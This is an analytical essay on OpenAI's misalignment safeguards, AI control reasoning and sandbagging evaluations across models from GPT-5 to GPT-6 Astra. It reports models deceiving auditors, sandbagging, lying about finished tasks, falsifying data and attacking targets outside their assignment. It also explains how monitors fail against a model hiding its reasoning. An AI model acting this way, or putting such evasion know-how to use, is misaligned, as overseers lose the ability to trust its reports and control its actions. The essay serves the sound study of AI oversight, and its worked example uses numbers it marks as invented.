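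**System architecture** also suits control-style reasoning. Restricting an agent's access makes it less useful, since it needs some access to do its work. The suggested evidence includes "canary evaluations", which test the model against simpler versions of the real controls. If the model can't get past the simpler version, it probably can't get past the real one, and if it can, OpenAI has some warning. Sandbagging would make these tests unreliable too.

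In practice, OpenAI has combined the claims. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the protections for GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI treats alignment as the main protection against unauthorised actions by the model, with monitoring as a second layer that cannot replace alignment. For use inside the company, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists stricter isolation (architecture), an alignment evaluation that a model must pass first (alignment), and universal monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the work (oversight).

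### Which ratings require misalignment safeguards

The framework has no single rule for when OpenAI must put misalignment safeguards in place. The requirements attached to the Tracked Categories are the most specific:

| Rating | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | Required | Required before external deployment | None named |
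| High, cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
| High, AI self-improvement | Required | None named | None named |

If a model receives a Critical rating in any category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also says its approach to Critical models will have to withstand misalignment as well as malicious people inside or outside the company.

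At the High level, only the cybersecurity category explicitly requires safeguards against misalignment, and only for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI does not define "large-scale". In February 2026 it said it had intended this requirement only for models that also have long-range autonomy.

The omission is most surprising for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in that category when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model would probably work throughout the company's code, possibly including the code for its safeguards, yet OpenAI lists only security controls as a requirement. The cybersecurity row requires OpenAI to guard against misuse by customers who receive a High model as an agent, but it does not mention misaligned actions by the agent itself.

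Other passages suggest a wider rule. Read literally, the long-range autonomy entry requires a "misalignment" report for a High or Critical rating in any Tracked Category. That includes biology, even though its own row lists no misalignment safeguards. The appendix also offers its table of claims for High capability in any of the three categories.

The framework's terms do not clarify what the report must show. For the "misalignment" report, OpenAI refers readers to the section on whether safeguards are sufficient, which describes only one kind of Safeguards Report. The "misalignment" report is therefore most likely an ordinary Safeguards Report that addresses the misaligned-model route. The entry for undermining safeguards refers to a "Safeguards case", a term the framework uses nowhere else and does not define. It may be another name for the report, or for the argument inside it.

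Calling the document a "report" rather than a "case" could matter, because a report is complete once it contains the required information, however weak the evidence, while a safety case in the usual sense has to support its conclusion.

### A worked report with invented numbers

Suppose OpenAI plans to give an internal coding agent to all its engineers, and SAG has rated the agent High in cybersecurity. The agent, the tests and every number below are invented.

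This example report considers one route to harm, though a real report would cover many. While doing ordinary work, the agent makes an unauthorised change to the software that monitors OpenAI's models. The change weakens the monitor, which later misses a harmful action by this agent or a more capable successor.

OpenAI cannot claim a lack of autonomous capability, because the agent works unaided for hours. It relies on system architecture and system oversight.

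| Safeguard | Efficacy threshold (invented) | Test result (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions bar the agent from changing the monitoring software | No successes in 300 red-team attempts | 0 of 300 |
| An AI monitor checks each change before it takes effect | Flags at least 95% of harmful changes | 384 of 400, or 96% |
| An engineer reviews each flagged change | Rejects at least 85% of the harmful ones | 90% |

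Even if every safeguard passes its tests, OpenAI still has to work out the remaining risk. If a model fails in all 300 attempts to get past a safeguard, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three.

Oversight stops a harmful change only if the monitor flags it and the engineer then rejects it. The chance of both is 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4%, so 13.6% of harmful changes get past oversight. If permissions and oversight fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past both is 0.01 × 0.136, or about 0.14%.

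Failures of the permissions and of oversight may not be independent, because an agent skilled enough to get around the permissions may also be better at making a change look harmless. In the worst case, oversight fails every time the permissions fail, and the chance that both fail is 1%.

These are rates per attempt. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 13% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one. This calculation assumes that OpenAI keeps running the agent after catching it, which OpenAI should not do. The report should therefore include how quickly staff withdraw the agent after a first alert, since that is part of the safeguard. It should also list as a limitation that the red team may be less inventive than the agent.

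Suppose OpenAI's report on the same agent had instead relied on value alignment alone, using 5,000 test scenarios in which the agent never tried to make a harmful change. By the same statistical rule, the rate of attempts could be no higher than about 0.06%. This is lower than 0.14%, but the earlier figures estimate how often the agent would succeed if it tried, not how often it would try. The 0.06% also holds only if the agent behaves at work as it did in the tests. Under the rule of "one or more" claims, either report could be enough.

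SAG could accept the architecture and oversight report and recommend deployment. It could request a test of whether the two safeguards tend to fail together. It could also find the safeguards insufficient and recommend that two engineers approve every change to the monitoring software, or that only a small team use the agent. Limiting use to a small team would reduce the risk, but the deployment might then no longer be "large-scale", in which case the cybersecurity row would not require misalignment safeguards.

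### What OpenAI promises to publish

For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to publish its capability results, the scope of its testing, its reasons for deploying the model, and any other decisive factors. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also publish information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety.

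OpenAI does not promise to publish the Safeguards Report or SAG's recommendation. But its employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Outside experts may stress-test the safeguards, but only if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and good testing is available.

OpenAI described the cybersecurity section of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. It withheld details that attackers might find useful, but still disclosed that red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for general-purpose ways around one of its monitors and found six that worked on every test request. OpenAI said these did not block the release because other safeguards were in place. It also listed six areas of remaining risk, all of which concern misuse.

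The promise is less clear for internal deployments. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", and the framework does not say whether large-scale use inside the company counts as a major deployment. An agent used only inside OpenAI, like the one in the invented report, might therefore need misalignment safeguards without the public learning what they were.

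The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 closes part of this gap. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal models that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that justification might no longer hold. For its most capable models covered by EU law, it will decide at least every six months whether each model's safety report needs updating. It will publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but it does not promise to publish the full justification.

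## How far the 2025 text assumes a model that works against oversight

A safeguard that works on a cooperative model may fail on one that is trying to get past it. We can judge how far OpenAI planned for such a model in 2025 by asking whether the five misalignment claims, and the responses to sandbagging and undermining safeguards, would hold against a model trying to defeat them.

| Provision | Does it hold against a model trying to defeat it? |
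|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | Only if the model did not sandbag the tests |
| Value alignment | No |
| Instruction alignment | No |
| System oversight | It is meant to |
| System architecture | It is meant to |
| Response to sandbagging | Partly, once someone suspects sandbagging |
| Response to undermining safeguards | Against behaviour that testers have discovered, but not behaviour they have missed |

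### Value alignment and instruction alignment

If a model works against oversight, the two alignment claims are false by definition, because each amounts to saying that the model is not trying to defeat anything. Whether SAG would find out matters more for safety. The evidence OpenAI suggests is mostly good behaviour, which would not help SAG much to detect a false claim.

Under value alignment, OpenAI requires a model to have shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. Few indications could mean that the model does not scheme or that it hides its scheming well.

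One of Zach Stein-Perlman's main objections in his April 2025 AI Lab Watch review was that red-teaming cannot produce strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because the model might take catastrophic actions too rarely for any to turn up in testing. For example, if a model took such an action in one of every 100,000 tasks (an invented rate), there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in 5,000 tests, yet 10 million tasks in real use would produce about 100 on average. Testers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These figures assume that the model acts at random; if it can tell a test from real work, running more tests may not help at all.

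OpenAI also suggests looking at how earlier models behaved in use, which is even weaker evidence about a new model's intentions. In its statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI similarly cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

Methods that examine a model's internal workings might do better, since they could in principle distinguish an honest model from one that is pretending. OpenAI lists them as safeguards for value alignment, but not as ways to check the claim that a model is value-aligned.

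OpenAI's misalignment appendix also covers the case of an outsider who hijacks an agent. Instruction alignment is more useful there, because a model trained to rank instructions by authority is more likely to ignore the outsider's. The training doesn't provide this protection if the model itself is the adversary.

### Lack of autonomous capability

OpenAI's evidence for this claim is a capability test, which a model might deliberately fail, so the claim is only as reliable as OpenAI's defences against sandbagging.

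OpenAI also sets its standard for elicitation with human misuse in mind, rather than a misaligned model. Testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what "threat actors attempting to misuse the model" could get out of it. This makes sense for misuse, because criminals gain little from an ability that the model hides from them as well as from testers. But a misaligned model can use a hidden ability without anyone drawing it out, so a test could measure the risk of misuse correctly and still underestimate what the model could do on its own initiative.

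### System oversight and system architecture

The strongest control-style element in the 2025 text is OpenAI's suggestion that red-teamers test oversight with a deliberately adversarial agent. The result then holds whether or not the deployed model would cooperate with oversight, provided the agent is at least as resourceful as that model.

Other parts of the oversight claim are less secure. OpenAI wants people to be able to review a model's reasoning and specifies that the reasoning should be faithful, but it does not suggest a way to check faithfulness. It also proposes that an AI monitor supervise the agent. Elsewhere in the framework, it lists collusion with such monitors as a way of undermining safeguards, but the evidence it suggests for oversight includes no specific check for collusion.

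Restrictions built into the system architecture can contain a model regardless of its goals, provided the model can't get around them. This is hardest to ensure for a model rated High in cybersecurity, the only High rating that explicitly calls for misalignment safeguards.

Stein-Perlman sorted the five claims in much the same way. He accepted the claim about lack of autonomous capability and was "very concerned" about the two alignment claims. He thought the oversight and architecture claims could be good, but expected OpenAI's assessments of them to have deep flaws. The oversight claim explicitly covers "subversion of safeguards", so he went too far in writing that the misalignment appendix does not really consider a model that undermines its safeguards. He was right that OpenAI does not connect the appendix to the Undermining Safeguards Research Category.

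### The responses to sandbagging and undermining safeguards

A conservative upper bound is a sound response to a model that hides its ability, but someone has to suspect sandbagging first. If a model's automated test scores stay below the indicative thresholds, SAG can order a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts, but does not have to. A model that deliberately kept its scores below those thresholds might therefore never undergo the investigation most likely to reveal its sandbagging.

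In May 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that testers should assume potential sandbagging "at all times". He thought it very unwise to rely on automated tests alone when a model is anywhere near a threshold, and wanted OpenAI to be generous with deep dives. This would make testing slower and more expensive, a drawback for OpenAI, which introduced automated tests partly to keep up with more frequent releases.

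The response to undermining safeguards has a similar gap. OpenAI requires a safeguards case that is robust to the "discovered capability and/or propensity", so the case only has to withstand what testers have found. The general standard for misalignment safeguards likewise covers only "plausible known" routes to harm. Under control-style reasoning, developers would guard against a capability or propensity before discovering it, because a hostile model would try to hide the evidence.

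Mowshowitz objects to the method of listing threats and answering them one by one. He thinks it can work for models whose actions people can anticipate, but not against an opponent that is smarter or knows more than those people. Any safety argument has to start from some list of dangers, so his objection is partly to safety arguments in general. Some safeguards also depend less on the list than others. For example, cutting off an agent's internet access blocks every route that needs the internet, including ones nobody thought of.

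OpenAI does not spell out what follows if testers find that a model tends to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI could then hardly keep claiming value alignment, since the model would have shown clear signs of scheming, and the claim of instruction alignment would probably fail too. The safeguards report would have to rely on inability, oversight or architecture. The 2025 text therefore does lead to control-style reasoning, but only after testers have found this tendency. If they find only the ability to undermine safeguards, OpenAI could still rely on the alignment claims.

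### What "one or more" allows

The main limit on control-style reasoning in the framework is the "one or more" rule, which gives an alignment claim the same weight as an oversight claim. A report could therefore rest on alignment evidence alone and include nothing designed to work against a hostile model. SAG could reject such a report as insufficient, but OpenAI doesn't require it to. Stein-Perlman complained that "an unspecified subset" of the claims would be enough.

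This fits poorly with OpenAI's principle of defence in depth, layering protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. OpenAI's April 2025 announcement described Safeguards Reports as consistent with that principle, but a report with one claim for each route may have only one layer of protection.

Adding a second alignment claim would not help much, because if the model were scheming, the claims of value alignment and instruction alignment would both be false. Combining alignment with restricted access would be much stronger, because bad intentions alone do not give a model access.

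OpenAI applies the same "one or more" rule to safeguards against malicious users, where it is less of a problem. Two of the claims about those safeguards, robustness and usage monitoring, already assume an adversary. Trust-based access is closer to an alignment claim, since it relies on the people with access not wanting to do harm. But OpenAI can check who those people are and what they have done before, while a new model has no record to check.

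Mowshowitz read the misalignment appendix as more focused on control than this. In his account, OpenAI assumes a model might be misaligned and then gives a practical reason why a particular harm would not follow. That fairly describes three of the five claims. He recognised that the other two let OpenAI argue that the model is aligned, and wrote that he would not believe such an argument.

Mowshowitz also objected to the parts based on AI control. He considers control "suspect-but-reasonable" as one layer among several, but "madness" as the main plan. At most, he would use it narrowly and for as short a time as possible, and not to justify a general release. His objection is compatible with Stein-Perlman's doubt that OpenAI would recognise a hostile model, since he doubts that OpenAI would respond properly even if it did.

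### Did OpenAI borrow from control research?

Much of the appendix resembles the work on AI control that Redwood Research had begun publishing 16 months earlier. Both involve monitoring agents, restricting what they can do, and testing the protections against a deliberate adversary. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says that if a model's risks outweigh its benefits, it might deploy the model in "constrained environments", or release tools that the AI developed instead of the AI itself. Control researchers also want to get useful work out of models they do not trust. But OpenAI does not mention misalignment in that passage, and may have been thinking of misuse.

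None of this proves that OpenAI borrowed the ideas. In the footnotes to version 2, it credits Anthropic in connection with the reports and Meta for some of the tracking criteria, but cites no control research. In the announcement, it thanks "external researchers and industry peers" without naming any.

Neither of two people identified as close to the revision appears to have explained publicly where the misalignment appendix came from. The newsletter Obsolete identified them in April 2025, in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the former head of Preparedness, had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new framework. The other, Sandhini Agarwal, chaired SAG and was leading the company's safety governance work.

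OpenAI could have found similar ideas elsewhere. In February, two months before OpenAI's revision, Google DeepMind (2025) added an approach to "deceptive alignment" to its own framework. This is the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind describes itself as the first company to put a section on misalignment in such a framework.

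Computer security is an older possible source, and OpenAI and Redwood may have drawn on it separately. Security teams have long restricted access, kept logs and attacked their own systems to find weaknesses. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that his team borrows "a lot" from security, which already deals with employees who might be malicious (*Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, 2026). OpenAI has been less specific about its sources, though it traces its layered defences to aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles.

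Redwood Research says that one of its employees and one from METR later spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment, but this is not evidence about who influenced the 2025 text.

### The wider criticisms and OpenAI's reasons for flexibility

Overall, Stein-Perlman called the new framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". He welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objected that it promises to minimise risk "sufficiently" without defining the term. OpenAI could make that promise about a model at any level of danger, so readers learn very little from it about what the company will do.

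Mowshowitz concentrated on who could stop a release, and wanted the Preparedness team, SAG, the leadership and the board each to have a veto. He pointed out that the leadership can revise the framework. He credited OpenAI with being open about this, which he thought much better than making commitments it didn't intend to keep.

Coggins and colleagues took a more systematic approach in September 2025, using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for its users. They compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that OpenAI did not prioritise evaluations for 21 of them. For the risk that an AI pursues its own goals against human wishes, they found that the framework requests some research but no systematic evaluation.

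They sorted the provisions into classes, of which "demand" and "refuse" are the strongest because nobody can work around them. Only one of the provisions they quote is in either class, the rule that SAG cannot block the leadership's decisions.

Some of the paper's argument is weak. It finds that OpenAI "encourages" the deployment of models with Medium capabilities, partly because OpenAI dropped that label, but the 2023 framework already allowed such deployments. It also stresses that the framework is only a PDF file, as are most written policies. Its point about the leadership's discretion is much stronger because it follows directly from the text. The paper acknowledges that it examined one company's framework and three decision-making bodies, and did not systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation. It analyzes whether OpenAI has to act and does not test whether the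 safeguards would work against a hostile model.

*How we think about safety and alignment* had given OpenAI's reasons for flexibility. The company built revision into the framework "to avoid ossifying" as particular safety methods become obsolete. It now expects advanced AI to arrive through a series of increasingly useful systems, from each of which it can learn how to make the next one safer, rather than in a single jump as it once expected. On this view, detailed rules written in April 2025 might tie the company to methods that would later fail. The framework provides for a review at least once a year.

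These are good reasons not to prescribe methods, but less convincing reasons to leave the standard of proof open. OpenAI could have stayed free to choose its techniques and still required, for every route to severe harm, at least one claim designed to hold against a hostile model. Learning from deployment is also least reliable for a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

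Flexibility can also make it easier to lower standards. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their systems approached them. But very rigid rules might discourage a company from publishing a voluntary policy at all. Steven Adler criticised OpenAI for reducing its commitments, but was still "overall happy" with the update and noted that OpenAI wasn't strictly required to make it.

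### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat the same problem

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written provisions aimed more directly at a model that works against oversight, but both still allow alignment evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version) has a threshold for systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A developer whose systems reach it should make a strong argument that they will not carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. This argument may at first rest mainly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects some combination of restrictions, capability tests, monitoring and evidence about propensity, and it warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Anthropic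 recommends this for the whole industry and expects to meet the recommendation itself, but does not guarantee that it will. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried out such an argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judged the risk from Anthropic's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible", and METR independently reviewed their work. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses an alignment assessment as one of its claims. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, April version) sets a level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when Google cannot rule out that the model, without further safeguards, would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, but requires a safety case only at its higher, critical levels.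 At the stealth level, Google can accept the risk either because its safeguards are good enough or because it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful propensities, so alignment evidence alone can be enough there too.

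## Testing models for sandbagging since August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after revising the framework. The system card's section on sandbagging repeats the framework's definition and gives results from Apollo Research. METR also looked for sandbagging, and its work appears in the card under AI self-improvement.

### The outside tests of GPT-5

METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5. OpenAI gave it all the key background information it asked for and let it read the model's reasoning in some tests. OpenAI reports METR's tentative conclusion that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to replicate outside human control, or to mislead researchers significantly about its abilities or sabotage their work. METR expected this to stay true even if a model improved on GPT-5 as much as GPT-5 had improved on o3.

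The argument rested mainly on what GPT-5 could not do. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. This was about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3. METR thought a model would need far greater abilities to pose the dangers in question, but a sandbagging model could have scored low on purpose. METR therefore had a monitor based on o4-mini read 789 runs, and it found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR also identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and was confident that these failures were genuine.

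METR's staff read GPT-5's reasoning and found that the model sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. It once named the exact test environment, but in other runs it guessed wrong.

METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI. The company said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no tool or technique that would drastically raise the scores. METR said this information made it much more confident than it had been in earlier evaluations. Testers cannot see these things in a model's answers, and METR largely had to take OpenAI's word for them.

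METR acknowledged that it had used no rigorous countermeasures, so a sufficiently capable model could have sandbagged its tests. It thought GPT-5 would have needed an unlikely jump in ability to sandbag undetected. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and METR expected that later evaluations might need stronger elicitation through fine-tuning. It added that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can cause such harm inside the company before release.

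Apollo ran 26 evaluations with more than 4,600 samples, and had limited access to GPT-5's reasoning. It measured deceptive or "covert" actions in general, of which sandbagging is one kind. GPT-5 took such actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3 and 28% for a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. In a test about falsifying measurements, GPT-5 deceived auditors in 3.4% of runs when given an ordinary goal and in 20.7% when told that the goal was its only measure of success.

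Apollo Research later revised these figures, mostly because it had adopted a stricter definition of deception in one test. The change cut GPT-5's rate on that test from 57% to 2.1%. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives revised overall rates of 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3. Apollo also confirmed that GPT-5 would sometimes sandbag to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal.

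The revision also changed the findings on evaluation awareness. In 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how testers would grade it, and in 14% it specifically recognised a test of its alignment. Apollo Research had reported in the system card that awareness was less common in runs where GPT-5 deceived, and had treated this as some evidence that the model behaved better when it recognised a test. After reanalysing the data, Apollo no longer considered the correlation clear evidence, because differences between the tests explained it.

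An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model recognises test A as a test in 80% of runs and test B in 10%. It deceives in 1% of runs on test A and 10% on test B, whether or not it recognises the test. If testers pool equal numbers of runs from each, the model deceives in 2% of the runs where it recognises the test and about 8% of the others. Recognising the test therefore appears to reduce deception, although it had no effect in either test.

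### Training models not to scheme

A study that OpenAI and Apollo published in September 2025 gave stronger evidence that awareness affects behaviour, because the researchers altered awareness directly. The work began before GPT-5 and used o3 and o4-mini. Its main aim was to test whether training could reduce covert actions, which OpenAI defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

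The researchers used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to read a set of written principles and reason about them before it acts. The principles prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to report any violations. If it could not comply, it had to refuse the task and raise the problem with people. To check whether the training carried over to new situations, the researchers tested the models in more than 180 environments, which were built by different people and with different methods than the training tasks.

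| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions in the first two rows fell by a factor of about 30, but deception in the more realistic conversations fell by only about half. OpenAI cautioned that it had measured the two kinds of behaviour differently and did not fully understand the gap.

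The models became better at recognising tests during the anti-scheming training, which could account for part of the fall in covert actions. To test this, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being in a test, and rarer when they added such thoughts.

Recognising tests probably cannot account for all of the improvement. If o3 never recognised a test before training, and afterwards behaved well only when it recognised one, it would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests to bring the rate down from 13% to 0.4%. But the results do not show how much of the improvement would have lasted in real use, and a few serious failures remained even in the tests.

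Awareness also rose during ordinary training to improve capabilities, so avoiding anti-scheming training would not have solved the problem. Two days after publication, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that models' ability to recognise tests might be improving faster than researchers' ability to test them.

### From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's later system cards partly support him. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that Apollo had found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, strategically sandbagged at raised rates in specific tasks. The model was also more likely than GPT-5 to claim falsely that it had finished some tasks. Apollo thought both might reflect a greater tendency towards reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting a test instead of doing the task. It still considered the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic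 harm through scheming. METR tested the model for two weeks and did not think that sandbagging had significantly affected its results. The two findings are compatible, since Apollo designs some of its tests to give a model a reason to underperform.

The GPT-5.2 card in December 2025 also has a sandbagging section. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February 2026, and OpenAI concluded from its tests that it could rule out High capability in AI self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thought the model was clearly better than its predecessor and that its poor results on these tests raised the question of sandbagging. A poor score is weak evidence of sandbagging by itself, because the tests may measure something that did not improve. Apollo carried out the sandbagging assessment for the GPT-5.3-Codex card and reported that the model had strong sabotage capabilities.

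In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was the first of its models that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's "deferred subversion" tasks, in which a model can protect a longer-term goal by underperforming now. In a test much like the 2024 maths test, GPT-5.5 got 99.6% right despite an incentive to score below 50%. However, in 52% of those samples it said it suspected an alignment test, and in some it correctly described the exercise as a test of sandbagging or deception. It voiced no suspicion of an alignment test in the samples without the incentive.

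The suspicion GPT-5.5 voiced cannot explain its high score. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples in which it voiced no suspicion, it still answered more than 99% of those correctly. Either GPT-5.5 had no inclination to sandbag in this test, or it recognised the test more often than its reasoning revealed. GPT-5.5 was not always honest, though. When Apollo gave it an impossible programming task, it lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

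In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, also kept its accuracy on one sandbagging test when it had a reason to answer wrongly. It expressed awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the lower rate might mean either that Sol was less aware or that its awareness was harder to see. In another sandbagging test, Sol completely misunderstood the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Such a mistake can still distort the result, because the model may adjust its behaviour to what it wrongly thinks is being tested.

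| Model | What testers found about sandbagging | Voiced awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | No clear evidence in METR's runs; some sandbagging in Apollo's tests | 14% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Raised rates in specific tasks | Similar to GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | None on Apollo's deferred subversion tasks | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | No drop in accuracy on one test when it had a reason to fail | 16% |
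| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Could sandbag on instruction, mostly undetected | 41% to 51%, depending on reasoning effort |

The last column doesn't show a reliable trend, because Apollo's tests and the models' settings changed between cards. For example, the rate for GPT-5.5 is 22% in its own card, 43% in the next and 28% in the card for GPT-6 Astra. Comparisons within one card are safer, but they also have gaps. OpenAI explains in the Astra card that Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it is unclear how Apollo had arrived at Sol's 16%.

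### Why awareness weakens a clean result

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results do not show how it behaves when it believes the consequences are real. In the Astra card, OpenAI compares tests in which a model reasons about its graders or monitors to tests whose contents it saw in training.

How much this matters depends on how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Astra had silently recognised half of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of those, its rate in the other half would be about 0.34%, which is still low. If it had recognised 99% of them, its rate in the rest would be 17%. Apollo had only three days for its tests and could see the model's reasoning for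 two of them. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by making a test resemble ordinary work. It took more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents and simulated how Astra would continue them. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misalignment than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced awareness, so voiced awareness does not explain the difference.

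The possibility that a model recognises a test without saying so is harder to dismiss. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how hard a maths problem could be before each model needed to write down its reasoning to solve it. Sol could solve problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, and Astra could solve ones that take about 31 minutes, although AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down may also be able to recognise a test that way.

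A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make a bad result unreliable. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated, the exercises would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But AISI noted that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

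### Astra's ability to sandbag on instruction

OpenAI told Astra to underperform and tested whether monitors would notice. It used 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and 50 tasks from a benchmark called Monorepo-Bench that involved making changes to a large code base. OpenAI sometimes also told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, or told it to avoid detection. The monitors did not see any of these instructions.

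Accuracy on the dangerous-knowledge questions fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both Astra and Sol, so the models concealed about 19% of what they could answer. The invented upper bound in the earlier worked example could allow for only about half that share.

A monitor looking specifically for sandbagging in the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, even when Sol was told to avoid detection. Under the same instructions, it caught fewer than 11% of Astra's. It caught none of Astra's on the coding tasks, where Sol had not sandbagged even when asked. OpenAI also tested the first layer of its actual monitoring system, which has access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning. On the dangerous-knowledge questions, this layer caught almost no sandbagging by either model under any instructions. On the coding tasks, it caught 2% of Astra's sandbagging when Astra was trying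 to hide it, and less than half when Astra was not. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

OpenAI then examined whether Astra could distort a test of how well OpenAI's monitors worked. When told to be harder to monitor, Astra revealed less about its cheating on coding tasks, while Sol revealed about as much as before. Astra could not make itself easier to monitor on request, but it would not need to do so to distort the test. If it reasoned openly during the test and less openly afterwards, OpenAI would overestimate its monitors.

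These findings establish ability, but the framework defines sandbagging as ability and propensity together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. On the dangerous-knowledge questions, merely telling Astra about the monitor did not lead it to hide its sandbagging. In a separate hacking test, however, the same kind of information alone made its reasoning less revealing. Astra behaved better than Sol in the other alignment tests, but evaluation awareness makes those results hard to interpret.

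### Whether OpenAI has used the framework's responses

The framework's two responses to sandbagging are better elicitation and a conservative upper bound. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly used either after finding or suspecting sandbagging.

OpenAI has tried to improve elicitation in general. It let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max work through up to ten context windows (the amount of text it can handle at a time) so that it could complete long cybersecurity tasks. SAG also recommended that OpenAI keep making sure outside testers could draw out enough of its models' abilities. Both steps make sense for a model that isn't sandbagging but lacks adequate tools. OpenAI did not present either as a response to the sandbagging that Apollo had found in the same model.

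In the Astra card, OpenAI uses the phrase "conservative upper bound" to describe its usual practice of counting refusals as correct answers. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this practice raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

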